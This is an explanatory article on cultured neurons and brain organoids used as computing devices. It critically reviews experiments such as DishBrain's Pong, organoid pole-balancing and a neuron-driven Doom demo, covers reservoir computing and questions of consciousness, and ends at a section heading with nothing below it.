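# Brain organoids and cultured neurons as computing devices, and whether they could be conscious

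## What cultured-neuron and organoid processors are

A biological processor is a device that uses living neurons, connected to electronics, to turn inputs into outputs. The neurons grow in a dish whose floor is a chip. Electrodes in the chip send small electrical pulses into the tissue and record the activity that follows. A computer then converts that activity into a useful output, such as a steering command for a robot or an estimate of which of several patterns of pulses the tissue has just received. Researchers also call such a device wetware, by analogy with hardware and software. Early devices, around 2000, used cells from rat embryos. Many now use human cells, and some use neural organoids (also called brain organoids), which are small three-dimensional tissues that grow from stem cells and organise themselves to resemble part of a developing brain.

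Neurons suit this purpose because they already signal electrically. A neuron that receives enough input fires a spike (also called an action potential), which is a pulse of voltage lasting about a thousandth of a second. The spike travels along the cell to its synapses, the junctions through which the cell affects other neurons. Synapses can grow stronger or weaker with use. Even outside a brain, neurons placed together in a dish regrow connections and start to fire within days.

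### From a skin cell to a neuron

Surgeons can seldom take living tissue from a human brain, so laboratories make human neurons from cells that are easier to get. These usually come from skin, hair or blood, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' review *Neural organoids*. A skin cell has the same genes as a neuron but is specialised to use them differently. In 2006 Kazutoshi Takahashi and Shinya Yamanaka reversed this specialisation in mouse cells by adding four genes, and in 2007 their group did the same with cells from adult human skin. The resulting cells are called induced pluripotent stem cells. "Pluripotent" means that they can turn into almost any type of cell in the body, as the cells of a very early embryo can.

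Researchers then bathe the stem cells in nutrients and growth factors that push them towards neuroectoderm, the embryonic layer that develops into the brain and spinal cord. The cells become neural stem cells, which produce neurons and supporting cells called glia. The finished tissue is genetically identical to the donor's.

Some laboratories instead use embryonic stem cells, taken from embryos left over from fertility treatment, or fragments of fetal brain donated after a termination. Fetal tissue may reproduce fetal development more accurately than reprogrammed cells do, and researchers told the Nuffield Council that interest in it is growing. Reprogramming is still easier, because a specialist laboratory can buy a kit for it or order ready-made cells from a biobank.

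### Flat cultures, organoids and assembloids

A neural culture consists of living neurons and supporting cells grown in a dish, usually as a flat layer. In a typical procedure, described in *Adaptive Flight Control With Living Neuronal Networks on Microelectrode Arrays*, DeMarse and Dockendorf loosened the cortex of rat embryos with an enzyme, broke it up into separate cells, and put a drop holding about 25,000 of them on a surface treated to make cells stick. The neurons began to fire spontaneously after three to five days, and by the tenth day the whole layer was firing in synchronised bursts. Such a culture lacks the cortex's architecture because the preparation destroys the original layout and the cells reconnect with whatever lies near them.

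An organoid keeps more of the brain's structure than cultured neurons do. It begins as a ball of stem cells. The review *Advances in organoid imaging and automated morphometric analysis* describes the 2013 work that gave the field its name, in which a group led by Madeline Lancaster steered such balls towards neural tissue inside a supporting gel called Matrigel and kept them moving in a rotating bioreactor. The tissue then organized itself, forming regions that resembled the cortex, midbrain, hindbrain and retina. An organoid that develops several regions like this is called "unguided". To make a "guided" organoid, researchers adjust the protocol so that the tissue models a single region, such as the hippocampus or cerebellum.

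Reviewers differ on how brain-like organoids are. *The translational journey of human pluripotent stem cells* describes zones of dividing stem cells with layers of maturing cortical neurons, arranged as in the fetal brain during the first six months of pregnancy. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Patel, Tanveer and colleagues, 2025), a review partly written at the company Cortical Labs, states that organoids typically form no proper layers or long-range connections. Variation between organoids probably explains much of the disagreement. Layers do appear, but *Recreating the human brain* notes that their arrangement is not reproducible from one organoid to the next.

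An assembloid is two or more organoids joined so that they form working connections. The review *Human Brain Organoids* also uses the term for organoids combined with other specialised cells. Researchers grow each part separately, then press them together, and nerve fibres grow across the join. The first assembloids date from 2017. In a later one, which included muscle, stimulating the cortical part made the muscle twitch. In 2025 researchers joined four organoids to rebuild the pathway that carries touch and pain signals from the body's periphery through the spinal cord and thalamus to the cortex.

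### The electrode array and the closed loop

A multi-electrode array is a chip whose electrodes record from and stimulate the cells growing on it. The classic version has about 60 electrodes, each roughly the size of a cell, in the floor of a culture dish. The electrodes sit outside the cells and don't harm them, so recording can continue as long as the culture lives.

An electrode records a faint, noisy voltage. DeMarse and Dockendorf sampled it 25,000 times a second on every channel and counted a spike whenever it differed from the baseline by more than five times the estimated noise. Several neurons may lie within range of one electrode, and Patel and colleagues describe the usual way to tell them apart, called spike sorting. Software filters out slow fluctuations, subtracts the noise common to all channels, and groups the remaining spikes by waveform shape, assuming that each neuron has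 its own.

The same electrodes deliver input as electric current. In the Florida experiment, a 0.6-volt pulse lasting a fifth of a millisecond was enough to make nearby neurons fire. Their spikes crossed synapses to other neurons, and a burst of activity ran through the network for 100 to 200 milliseconds. This method is imprecise, because 60 electrodes for 25,000 cells is only one for every 400 or so, and a flat array touches only the underside of an organoid. *Brain Organoid Computing* (Talavera and Ulmann, 2025) concludes that no general method yet exists for reliably getting information into and out of an organoid.

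Stimulation is open-loop if the pulses follow a fixed programme, and closed-loop if the tissue's activity changes the stimulation it receives next. Steve Potter's laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology preferred closed loops because most of what a wild animal senses results from what it has just done.

One of the laboratory's robots illustrates this circuit. Potter, DeMarse and colleagues (2004) report in *Hybrots* that when they gave a culture two pulses in quick succession, its response to the second depended on the delay between them. In every culture they tried, the second response was stronger than normal when the delay was under 30 milliseconds and weaker when it was 100 to 500 milliseconds. Alexander Shkolnik, a student in the group, used this effect to make one wheeled robot follow another. The system measured the distance between the robots and converted it into a delay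 between two pulses, which electrodes delivered to the neurons. Software then measured the size of the neurons' response and used it to set how far the robot rolled towards its target. This movement changed the distance between the robots, and therefore the delay between the next two pulses, so the neurons' firing helped set the timing of their next stimulation.

Shkolnik matched the tissue's existing response curve to a task that needed such a curve, so the neurons did not have to learn anything. A closed loop makes learning possible, but a robot's sensible behavior in one does not prove that learning has taken place.

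### Limits of the tissue

Organoids have no blood vessels, so oxygen and nutrients reach the inner cells only by seeping in from the surrounding fluid. Beyond a few millimetres, too little gets through and the core dies. Estimates of how many cells fit inside that limit vary widely. *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research*, Stanford University's report of a November 2025 conference at Asilomar, California, gives one to two million neurons for today's larger organoids, about as many as in a bee's brain. The Nuffield Council describes a typical organoid as the size of a lentil, with several million brain cells. Talavera and Ulmann put the figure nearer 100,000. Differences in organoid size and age may explain some of the spread, and any comparison with an animal depends on which organoid is meant. Even an organoid with two million neurons would have only one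 for every 45,000 in a human brain.

Most organoids in use resemble the brain of a fetus a few months after conception, though some that laboratories have kept for years show certain features of a newborn's. How long the tissue survives therefore matters. The oldest organoids on record have lived for five years. Potter and colleagues kept flat rat cultures alive for more than two years by sealing the dishes under a membrane that let gas through but kept water in. This guarded against infection and evaporation, which they had identified as the main causes of death. Working devices have shorter lives, which Talavera and Ulmann put at about 100 days to 15 months or more, depending on upkeep and use. They rank short life among the technology's biggest problems.

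Variation between one piece of tissue and the next may be a serious problem for computing. Organoids grown from the same recipe differ in size, structure and mix of cells, and laboratories struggle to repeat one another's results. Flat cultures also vary, and before DeMarse and Dockendorf could use one, they had to find electrodes that both picked up spontaneous firing and could trigger a response. Because two organoids are wired differently, a method of stimulation tuned to one may fail on the other, whereas two silicon chips of the same model will run the same program.

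Researchers are working on these problems by building artificial channels that carry fluid through the tissue and by transplanting organoids into rats and mice, where the animal's blood vessels grow into them. A transplant supplies what the dish lacks, but the organoid then becomes part of the animal's nervous system.

### From the animat to commercial devices

Biologists have kept neurons alive outside the body since the early twentieth century. In 1979 and 1980, Guenter Gross and Jerome Pine independently described electrode arrays for recording from them. Ordinary computers took another two decades to become fast enough to process data from 60 electrodes and respond to the tissue while it was still active.

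Potter and Thomas DeMarse, then at the California Institute of Technology, were among the first to use that speed. In *Neurally Controlled Computer-simulated Animals*, DeMarse, Wagenaar and colleagues (2000) described what they called the first neurally controlled animat, a simulated animal whose movements depended on the firing of a rat culture. The culture received feedback about the animal's virtual surroundings as patterns of pulses in under a tenth of a second. In *The Neurally-controlled Artificial Animal*, DeMarse, Wagenaar and Potter (2002) gave a culture a physical body, a small robot with infrared sensors in a circular pen. The group also worked with artists at the University of Western Australia to make MEART, a drawing arm in Perth controlled by neurons in Atlanta. The system compared a camera image of the drawing with a portrait, and the difference triggered the next stimulation.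 Potter and colleagues compared MEART's artistic ability to a toddler's.

The best-known device of the period is DeMarse and Dockendorf's autopilot, which made the news in 2004. They assigned one electrode to the pitch of a simulated F-22 fighter and another to its roll. In each cycle both electrodes delivered nine pulses, about five seconds apart, which gradually changed how strongly the network responded. A single probe pulse then measured the response. If w(t) is the number of spikes in the t-th millisecond after the probe, and w₀(t) the number at the start of the experiment, the correction to the aircraft's controls was

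c = Σ [w(t) − w₀(t)], summed from t = 0 to t = e,

where e grows with the aircraft's error, on a scale that runs from level flight to fully upside down. At first w equals w₀, so the correction is zero and the aircraft drifts. As the pulses change the network, the corrections grow, and after several minutes the aircraft typically held within 10 degrees of level.

DeMarse and Dockendorf rightly put "learn" in quotation marks. According to the step-by-step procedure, the nine pulses arrived in every cycle, however well or badly the aircraft was flying. The network kept changing after it had passed the best setting, so the corrections grew too large and the aircraft began to rock from side to side. The neurons served as adjustable weights in a calculation the computer carried out. Potter and colleagues, writing about their robots, said their overview was "conspicuously lacking" in any demonstration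 of the cognitive traits they had set out to study.

Organoids came from a separate line of research in developmental biology. In 2001 researchers grew human stem cells into rosettes, small rings of early neural tissue. Three-dimensional cortical tissue followed in 2008, a rudimentary retina in 2011, and Lancaster's organoids in 2013. The aim was medical, and an early success was a model of microcephaly, a condition in which the brain grows too small. The two lines of research came together after DishBrain, a flat culture of neurons, drew wide attention in 2022 by playing the video game Pong. The Swiss company FinalSpark now rents remote access to living neural tissue through its Neuroplatform, and Cortical Labs sells the CL1, a boxed computer with neurons inside.

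### Neither organism nor brain

DeMarse said in the University of Florida's *"Brain" In A Dish Acts As Autopilot Living Computer* that the cells in his dish reconnected to form "a living neural network — a brain". The Nuffield Council regards even organoids as only models of the brain and its parts, too unlike brains to need immediate legal protection. Calling something in a dish a brain raises the question of whether it could have a mind. Consciousness is having any subjective experience, even one that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Sentience is the capacity to have feelings, such as pain or pleasure, though some researchers in the field use the word for much less.

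A biological processor contains living neurons, in many cases human ones, which fire, form synapses and respond to input. In humans and other mammals, neurons are part of a brain with a particular structure, in a body that feeds itself, regulates its temperature and chemistry, senses its surroundings and moves. When a mammal learns to avoid a hot surface, we don't have to decide which of these features accounts for its pain, because they are all present. The Asilomar report notes that an organoid outside an animal has no sense organs, no muscles or other means of acting, and no regulation of an internal environment. A technician changes the fluid that keeps the cells alive, and a programmer decides what the pulses stand for. Whether such a device could feel anything therefore depends on which of the missing features experience requires.

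## Learning: what neurons in a dish did in Pong and other games

Learning is a change in the tissue that results from past input, improves performance at a task, and remains after the input stops. How long it must remain is partly a matter of convention. A change that lasts for minutes is called short-term learning, and one that lasts for days is called long-term learning.

Much of what happens in a dish is not learning in this sense. Some changes in activity are temporary. The paired pulses that steered Shkolnik's robot altered a culture's response for half a second at most, and a network may fire more for a few minutes simply because recent stimulation has left it excitable. The surrounding software can also raise a score by searching for better electrodes or adjusting how it converts spikes into movements, even if the neurons respond exactly as they did at the start.

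To credit the neurons with learning, an experimenter therefore has to hold the software fixed, compare the trained tissue with tissue that received the same stimulation at moments unrelated to its performance, and test again after a rest to see whether the change lasts. Few early experiments met these conditions. Chao, Bakkum and Potter (2008), in *Shaping Embodied Neural Networks for Adaptive Goal-directed Behavior*, noted that some earlier robots had avoided obstacles or followed objects deterministically, without learning. Researchers still use the word "learning" loosely. The review *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* describes the flight-simulator cultures as having learned to hold an aircraft stable, although their training pulses did not depend on performance.

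### One rally of Pong

DishBrain, a system from the Melbourne company Cortical Labs, connected flat cultures of neurons to a simplified Pong, in which a paddle has to meet a moving ball. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues described it in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (2022), using "sentience" to mean responsiveness to sensory input. Each culture started from about 800,000 cortical cells from mouse embryos or about a million human cells made from stem cells. The cells grew on a chip with about 26,000 electrodes, of which the system could read 1,024 at a time. The researchers placed eight stimulating electrodes in one area of the chip, which they treated as sensory. They divided the remaining recording electrodes between two "motor regions", one for moving the paddle up and one for moving it down.

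Each rally starts with the ball moving in a random direction. The software sends 75-millivolt pulses to whichever of the eight electrodes represents the ball's position relative to the paddle. The pulse rate is four a second when the ball is at the far wall and rises steadily to 40 a second as the ball reaches the paddle's side. Nearby neurons respond, and activity spreads through the network. Every hundredth of a second, the software counts the spikes in the two motor regions and moves the paddle in the direction assigned to the more active one.

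If the paddle hits the ball, all eight electrodes pulse together at 100 hertz (100 times a second) for a tenth of a second, always in the same way, and the ball bounces back into play. If the paddle misses, the culture receives four seconds of stronger pulses, at 150 millivolts and 5 hertz, at random electrodes and random moments. After a four-second pause, a new ball starts moving. The length of a rally is the number of hits before the miss.

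Very little in this setup, apart from the neurons, could improve. The software did rescale the activity of the two motor regions towards a common target, because a culture that was naturally busier on one side would otherwise have driven the paddle into a corner. But no trained program translated the spikes into paddle movements, and every culture had the same layout of regions. In pilot work, the researchers had found that the chip's own stimulation pulses were leaking into the recordings and being counted as neural activity, so in the final version the software ignored all motor readings whenever it sent a pulse.

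### The main result

The main experiment covered 399 sessions, and the analysis compared the first five minutes of each with minutes 6 to 20. There were three kinds of control. Some chips held only the nutrient medium, without cells, which would expose any remaining electrical leakage. In "rest" sessions living cultures moved the paddle but received no information about the ball. In simulated sessions random noise moved the paddle. The supplementary tables give these average rally lengths:

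| Group | Sessions | Source of the sessions | Hits per rally, minutes 0–5 | Hits per rally, minutes 6–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human neurons | 138 | 11 cultures | 0.67 | 1.13 |
| Mouse neurons | 101 | 9 cultures | 0.78 | 1.02 |
| Medium only | 80 | 6 chips | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Living cultures at rest | 42 | 20 cultures | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Simulated noise | 38 | 3 random seeds | 0.83 | 0.80 |

Only the two groups of neurons that received input from the game improved, and in the later period both did better than every control. Hedges' g, the usual measure of the size of such a difference, divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Human neurons had a g of 0.83 compared with the medium-only chips and 1.68 compared with simulated noise. For mouse neurons, the values were 0.55 and 1.30.

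The cultures' improvement at the game was modest. Each rally ends in one miss, so if rallies average r hits, the share of balls returned is roughly r / (1 + r). By this estimate, human cultures went from returning about 40% of balls to about 53%, while a chip with no cells on it returned about 47% throughout. In the later period, the human cultures still missed the first ball in 48% of rallies. Rallies of more than three hits rose from 4% to 11% of the human cultures' total, but the difference from the empty chips' 9% was not statistically significant.

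The human cultures' improvement is harder to interpret because they started poorly. In the first five minutes they did significantly worse than both the empty chips and the simulated noise. Kagan and colleagues suggest that this was initial maladaptive control or perhaps exploration. The first minutes of stimulation may instead have disturbed the network, so that part of the later improvement was recovery, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. But recovery alone would only bring the cultures back to the level of the controls, and they rose above it. The mouse cultures are easier to interpret because they began at a level statistically indistinguishable from the controls and still finished above them.

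### Taking away the feedback

During the game, a culture receives a lot of electrical stimulation, which might change its firing even if the stimulation is unrelated to the paddle. In a second experiment, with 486 sessions over three days, Kagan and colleagues varied what followed a hit or a miss. The stimulus condition was the game as described above. In the silent condition, a miss was followed by a period without any stimulation, after which the ball restarted in a random direction, and nothing special followed a hit. In the no-feedback condition, the culture still received pulses that encoded the ball's position, but a missed ball bounced off the wall behind the paddle and kept moving.

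The researchers compared each session with the same culture's performance at rest. In the later period, rallies were 43% longer than at rest in the stimulus condition, 21% longer with silent feedback and 8% longer with no feedback. Performance was better with stimulus than with silent feedback (g = 0.40), and better with silent feedback than with no feedback (g = 0.32). Performance improved significantly within sessions only in the stimulus condition.

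This is better evidence for learning than the first experiment, because the no-feedback cultures were alive and had the same information about the ball. But the conditions differ in more than feedback. Without restarts, the ball follows one continuous, predictable path. The cultures in the stimulus condition also received thousands of extra pulses. A stricter control would replay the random and regular pulses from one culture's game to a second culture, so that both received the same stimulation but the second culture's was unrelated to what it had just done. Kagan and colleagues acknowledge that the stimulation differed between their conditions, call their conclusions on this point tentative, and recommend experiments with stimulation decoupled from the game.

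In a separate control described in the supplement, the researchers put human embryonic kidney cells, which don't fire, on the chips. On the same measure, the kidney cells scored 19% above rest and chips with only medium scored 14%, compared with 45% for cortical cells. The gap between cortical and kidney cells is reassuring for the full game. But silent feedback produced only 21%, barely more than the kidney cells scored, which is another reason to be cautious about the silent condition.

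### The free energy explanation

Laboratory animals learn because they get food for a correct response or a shock for a wrong one. A culture has no hunger, and the experimenters had no established way to reward it. They based their use of random pulses on the free energy principle, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who co-wrote the paper.

According to the principle, any system that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings behaves as if it were minimising the surprise of its sensory input. Surprise has an exact meaning here. If o is the input and p(o) is the probability that the system's internal model gives to it, the surprise is −ln p(o), which is large when the input was improbable. A system can't compute this directly, because it would have to consider every possible cause of the input. It can instead reduce a quantity called variational free energy, F. Let s stand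 for the hidden causes of the input and q(s) for the system's current estimate of them. Then

F = D[q(s) ‖ p(s | o)] − ln p(o),

where D measures how far the estimate lies from the best possible one. D is never negative, so F is never smaller than the surprise, and pushing F down keeps the surprise down too. There are two ways to do it. The system can revise its estimate so that it predicts the input better, or it can act on the world so that the input becomes what it predicted. Friston calls the second route, together with the choice of actions by their expected results, active inference.

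The "estimate" describes the state of the network, and the theory doesn't require the culture to have beliefs in the ordinary sense. For Pong, the theory predicts that if a miss brings unpredictable input and a hit always brings the same input, the network will drift towards patterns of firing that produce hits.

The better performance in the stimulus condition fits the prediction, but the silent condition is harder to explain. Total silence is the most predictable input possible, so on a simple reading a culture should settle into missing the ball. Kagan and colleagues reply that a miss still leads to more uncertainty than a hit, because the silence is followed by a ball moving in a random direction. On that reading, cultures improved more when the consequence of a miss was more unpredictable, as predicted. The same pattern would appear, though, if all that mattered was how conspicuously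 each condition marked a miss.

The researchers also looked for surprise inside the tissue. They divided the electrodes into 18 clusters of 50 and, for each window of a tenth of a second, estimated the probability p that a spike would occur. From this they computed the entropy,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p),

which is zero when firing is certain or absent and greatest when a spike is as likely as not. They predicted that entropy would be lower during play than at rest and would jump after random feedback, and they found both.

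This entropy result may not add much support for the theory. The formula measures how irregularly the neurons fire, whereas the theory is about how predictable their input is, and strong pulses at random sites will make almost any excitable tissue fire more irregularly. The comparison between conditions also went against the simplest version of the theory. Entropy divided by the number of spikes rose from 3.02 to 4.49 thousandths after random feedback, but from 2.81 to 5.23 thousandths after silence, which produced less improvement. The division may partly explain this, because when firing is sparse, the ratio goes up as spikes get rarer, so a quiet period can score high through arithmetic alone. Kagan and colleagues call the results supportive but not conclusive.

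They also offer an explanation that does not rely on the free energy principle. Synapses tend to strengthen when the neurons they connect are active together, and high-frequency stimulation promotes this strengthening. The regular burst after a hit could stabilise the connections that had just moved the paddle correctly, while the random pulses after a miss could disrupt those that had moved it wrongly. This explanation predicts the same improvement as the free energy one, and the experiment does not distinguish between them.

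### How much the Pong data can bear

The 138 human sessions came from 11 cultures, about 12 or 13 sessions each, and the 101 mouse sessions came from nine. Sessions with the same culture are likely to resemble one another because they share the same wiring and electrodes. Kagan and colleagues nevertheless analysed each session as an independent observation, as the supplement's degrees of freedom show. Degrees of freedom count the independent pieces of information behind a statistical test. The main comparison has 394 (399 sessions minus five groups), and the feedback experiment has 483 (486 sessions minus three groups).

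Treating repeated measurements as independent makes results look more certain than they are. A standard formula gives the number of independent observations to which n sessions are equivalent, if each culture contributed m of them and ρ is the correlation between sessions from the same culture:

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The paper does not give ρ. If it were 0.5, the 138 human sessions would carry about as much information as 20 independent ones. The improvement within sessions might well be strong enough to survive this correction, especially in the human cultures. Finer claims, such as that human neurons outperform mouse neurons, are much less certain. In the later period of the main experiment, that difference has a p-value of 0.046, just under the conventional threshold of 0.05, without any correction for repeated sessions. The pilot studies gave a lower p-value, 0.001, but the difference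 was small (0.84 hits per rally against 0.80), and that analysis also counted every session separately. The human and mouse cultures also differed in age and preparation.

The team did not randomly assign cultures to conditions, fix the sample size in advance, or conceal the conditions from the people running the sessions, reasoning that the automated set-up left no room for experimenter bias. They did conceal conditions where possible before the final analysis, and made the recordings and code public so other groups can reanalyse the data.

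Kagan works for Cortical Labs, which sells computers that contain living neurons and benefits from the belief that such neurons learn. He and Kitchen own shares in the company and have an interest in related patents, and two other authors received funding from it. The paper declares these interests. They don't make the data wrong, but they make confirmation by a laboratory without such ties more valuable.

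Improvement at Pong is also weaker evidence of anything brain-like than it may seem. In *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues cite work in which a hydrogel, a water-filled polymer with no cells in it, reportedly improved at Pong when connected to the game through electrodes. They take this as a warning that such experiments need careful controls. A material whose response depends on its recent stimulation has a kind of memory, which may be enough to raise its score in a suitable closed loop.

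The most important limit is that performance improved within sessions, but Kagan and colleagues did not find robust improvement from one day to the next. The cultures "appeared to relearn associations with each new session", and the researchers point out that cortical neurons are not specialised for long-term memory. The DishBrain results are therefore reasonable evidence of a short-term change that depended on feedback and raised performance a little above chance. The scores can't show whether that change involved lasting alterations to synapses or a temporary state of the network.

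### Balancing a pole

Robbins and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Cruz, gave organoids a harder task, the cart-pole problem, which is a standard test in engineering. A pole stands on a cart and will topple unless the cart keeps moving to balance it. Pong only requires being in the right place from time to time, whereas a short lapse in balancing the pole ends the attempt.

The team used organoids of mouse cortex on the same make of chip as DishBrain. They first recorded spontaneous activity to locate probable single neurons, which they called units, and then stimulated each unit 50 times to see which others responded. Based on these responses, they picked two units to receive information about the pole's angle, two whose firing would push the cart left or right, and five to twelve others for training. An attempt ended when the pole leaned more than 16 degrees from vertical.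 The organoid made one attempt after another for about 15 minutes, then rested for 45 minutes.

Training pulses came only between attempts, and only if the average time of the last five attempts had fallen below that of the last twenty. Each main experiment ran at least two of three conditions in turn on the same organoid, one per 15-minute cycle. In the null condition, the organoid received no training pulses. In the random condition, it received pulses at five randomly chosen training units. In the adaptive condition, a reinforcement-learning program, software that repeats choices that have led to better results, picked a pair of units to receive the pulses. The program kept a running score for each pair, raising it when longer balancing followed and lowering it when balancing got worse.

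The team simulated controllers that pushed the cart at random and set the threshold for success at the cutoff for the top 1% of the best controller's performance, which was 20.5 seconds. A 15-minute cycle was "proficient" if the 90th percentile of its balancing times exceeded that threshold. When the conditions alternated, 22.8% of adaptive cycles were proficient (21 of 92), compared with 4.4% of cycles with random pulses (3 of 68) and 2.3% of cycles with no pulses (3 of 131). In one experiment, the balancing time rose from about 10 seconds to more than 60.

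A larger figure has been more widely reported. UC Santa Cruz's *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* (2026), which announced the study's publication in *Cell Reports*, compares a success rate of 46% under adaptive training with 4.5% under random training. ScienceAlert's *Scientists grew mini brains then trained them to solve an engineering problem* gives nearly the same figures. In the December 2024 preprint, however, the figure of about 45% comes from separate, longer runs of uninterrupted adaptive training, while the random-training figure comes from experiments that alternated between conditions. The like-for-like comparison is 22.8% under adaptive training with 4.4% under random training, still a fivefold difference.

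In this experiment, the program chose only the training pulses, and it did not send any of them while the organoid was balancing the pole. During an attempt, fixed rules converted the pole's angle into pulses and the organoid's spikes into force, so any gain in balancing had to come from a change in how the organoid responded. Late in a successful cycle, the firing of the output units varied with the pole's angle in an orderly way, which it had not done at the start.

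However, the program did the searching for a better response. It tested pairs of units, recorded which had helped and used them again. The organoid changed when the pulses arrived, but nothing in the results suggests that it registered success or failure in any other way. Robbins compares the program to an artificial coach, which is fair as long as it's clear that the coach determined what to correct. In DishBrain, by contrast, the feedback followed one fixed rule, and nobody chose pulses to suit a particular culture.

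The statistics have weaknesses too. The random condition stimulated five units and the adaptive condition two, so the conditions differed in the size of the pattern as well as in how it was chosen. The tests treated cycles as independent, though they all came from 16 organoids. The strength of the direct connections between the chosen units before training accounted for about 45% of the variation in each experiment's best performance. The experimenters chose different input and output units if an organoid never balanced the pole for 10 seconds in its first cycle.

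UC Santa Cruz reports that performance returned to its starting level after the 45-minute rest. David Haussler, one of the team's leaders, thinks longer-lasting gains will require more complex organoids, perhaps with several of the brain regions that animals use for learning. Lena Smirnova, a neurobiologist at Johns Hopkins University who works on organoid learning, told Science News that short-term memory is "a very good step" towards long-term memory (*Clumps of mouse brain cells can learn to play a virtual game*).

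This result, from a different laboratory, supports DishBrain's general claim that feedback through electrodes can improve neural tissue's performance within minutes. It does not replicate the Pong experiment, since the tissue, task and training method were all different. The Santa Cruz group has a commercial interest in the method, which the University of California's technology-transfer office advertises in *Organoid Training System and Methods*. Robbins (2025) has released the data and code.

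### Doom

In February 2026 Cortical Labs posted a video of human neurons playing *Doom*, a shooting game from 1993. According to Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom*, about 200,000 neurons controlled the character, which wandered, fired its weapons clumsily and died often. Kagan called their play "adaptive, real-time goal-directed learning". Sean Cole, an independent researcher, built the system for a hackathon that the company organised with Stanford University.

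In Doom, the software did far more than in Pong. According to DOOM Neuron's *PPO training*, an encoder program turned the state of the game into patterns of stimulation for the neurons, and a decoder program turned their spikes into actions. Proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement-learning method, trained the system. It collects a batch of play, estimates which actions did better than expected, and makes a limited adjustment so that those actions become more likely. The encoder learned which stimulation to deliver, so at least some of the learning took place in software.

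Cole warned that the decoder "tends to start becoming a policy head", meaning that it may learn to play the game by itself and ignore the neurons (Buntz 2026, *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence*). He therefore built in ablations, tests that replace the real spikes with random ones or with none. In the notes to his code, *doom-neuron*, he reports that the system did not learn in either test and concludes that the living neurons were responsible for the learning. He adds that the system in the video used the simplest kind of decoder, which scores each action by a weighted sum of the spikes, with no constant term.

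That design stops the decoder from playing alone, but it also makes the ablations less informative. If every spike count is zero, a weighted sum without a constant is zero for every action, whatever the weights, so the decoder has no basis for choosing and must fail. It must also fail with random spikes, because they carry no information about the game. Both tests show that the decoder needed a signal related to the game, but not that the neurons changed. A culture that passed the encoder's pulses along in the same way throughout would also do better than zeroed or random spikes.

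R&D World reran the code in software, without living cells, for 451 episodes. Its best episode with the signal intact scored −100, compared with −330 for random signals and −380 for no signal, though scores in every mode varied greatly with the random seed. This confirms that the decoder uses its input but, as the magazine points out, a run without neurons can't show that neurons learn.

Scientific American also reports that the neurons and algorithm together outperformed the algorithm alone, but the article gives no scores for this comparison and cites no paper. This would be the most interesting result, because the comparison is with a program that learns. DishBrain's simulated opponent was random noise, and the pole-balancing threshold came from random controllers, so neither study's controls show whether neurons learn faster or slower than software. It is also unclear what the algorithm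 alone would have had in place of the neurons, and a culture could help by transforming the signal in a useful way, without learning anything.

Cole's system could be used to test directly whether the neurons learn. After some training, an experimenter could freeze the encoder and decoder and let the neurons keep playing with feedback. Any further improvement would have to come from the tissue. If the score stopped rising as soon as the software stopped changing, the neurons would be acting as a fixed component, which may still be useful for computing but does not learn.

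## Computing: organoid processors, commercial platforms and the organoid intelligence programme

A component can compute without learning, as the circuits of a pocket calculator do. A device computes a function if its users have fixed ways of turning inputs into physical states and of reading off outputs, and the process in between reliably gives the right output for each input. In a biological processor, this process involves the encoder, the tissue and the readout, which is the program that interprets the spikes.

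Any of these parts may account for most of the system's performance. An elaborate encoder could extract all the relevant information before the first pulse, leaving the tissue to do little more than relay it. To measure the tissue's contribution, an experimenter has to remove it and test how well the encoder and readout perform alone. This problem is older than organoid computing. Engineers who test unusual hardware on speech usually convert each recording into a map of its frequencies first. Abreu Araujo, Riou and colleagues (2020), in *Role of non-linear data processing on speech recognition task*, tested magnetic oscillators in this way and found that the conversion played a critical part in successful recognition. They recommended scoring a device by how much it improves on the conversion alone.

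### Reservoir computing

Jordan, Kutter and colleagues (2024), in *Open and remotely accessible Neuroplatform for research in wetware computing*, explain why researchers can't train tissue the way they usually train artificial networks. They write a network's output as O = T(I, S), where I is the input, S is the set of adjustable parameters and T is the rule that produces the output from both. Training an artificial network means changing S until O matches the desired output, and software can set every number in S directly. Nobody can set the strength of a chosen synapse in an organoid. T is also unknown and changes over time.

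Reservoir computing avoids the problem by leaving the complex system, the "reservoir", untrained. Two equations describe the method:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t))

y(t) = W x(t)

Here u(t) is the input at time t, and x(t) is the state of the reservoir, such as the number of spikes at each electrode. The function f is what the reservoir does by itself, W is a table of weights, and y(t) is the answer. A program fits W to a set of examples by minimizing the squared difference between y and the correct answer, usually with a penalty on large weights. The method works if different inputs leave the reservoir in distinguishable states and traces of earlier inputs last for a while.

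A small example shows what this implies about learning. Suppose that a pulse may or may not arrive at each of two moments, and the device has to say whether exactly one pulse came. The tissue starts at rest, and its two electrodes follow the rules

x₁(t+1) = x₁(t) + u(t)

x₂(t+1) = x₁(t) · u(t)

The first electrode counts pulses, and the second responds only to a pulse that follows another. The device outputs "one" when y is above 0.5. The table shows y for three sets of weights that a training program might reach in turn.

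| Pulses | x₁ | x₂ | Exactly one? | y, W = (0, 0) | y, W = (1, 0) | y, W = (1, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 1 | 0 | Yes | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second only | 1 | 0 | Yes | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | No | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Accuracy | | | | 50% | 75% | 100% |

Accuracy doubles even though the tissue's responses never change, so the tissue has not learned anything. It still computes a useful intermediate result, because no weighted sum of the two raw inputs can get more than three of the four cases right.

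Many physical systems can serve as reservoirs. In 2003 researchers used ripples in a bucket of water to solve a problem of this kind and to distinguish the spoken words "zero" and "one". Success at such tasks, like the hydrogel's reported improvement at Pong, is not evidence that a system is brain-like.

### A reservoir of mouse neurons

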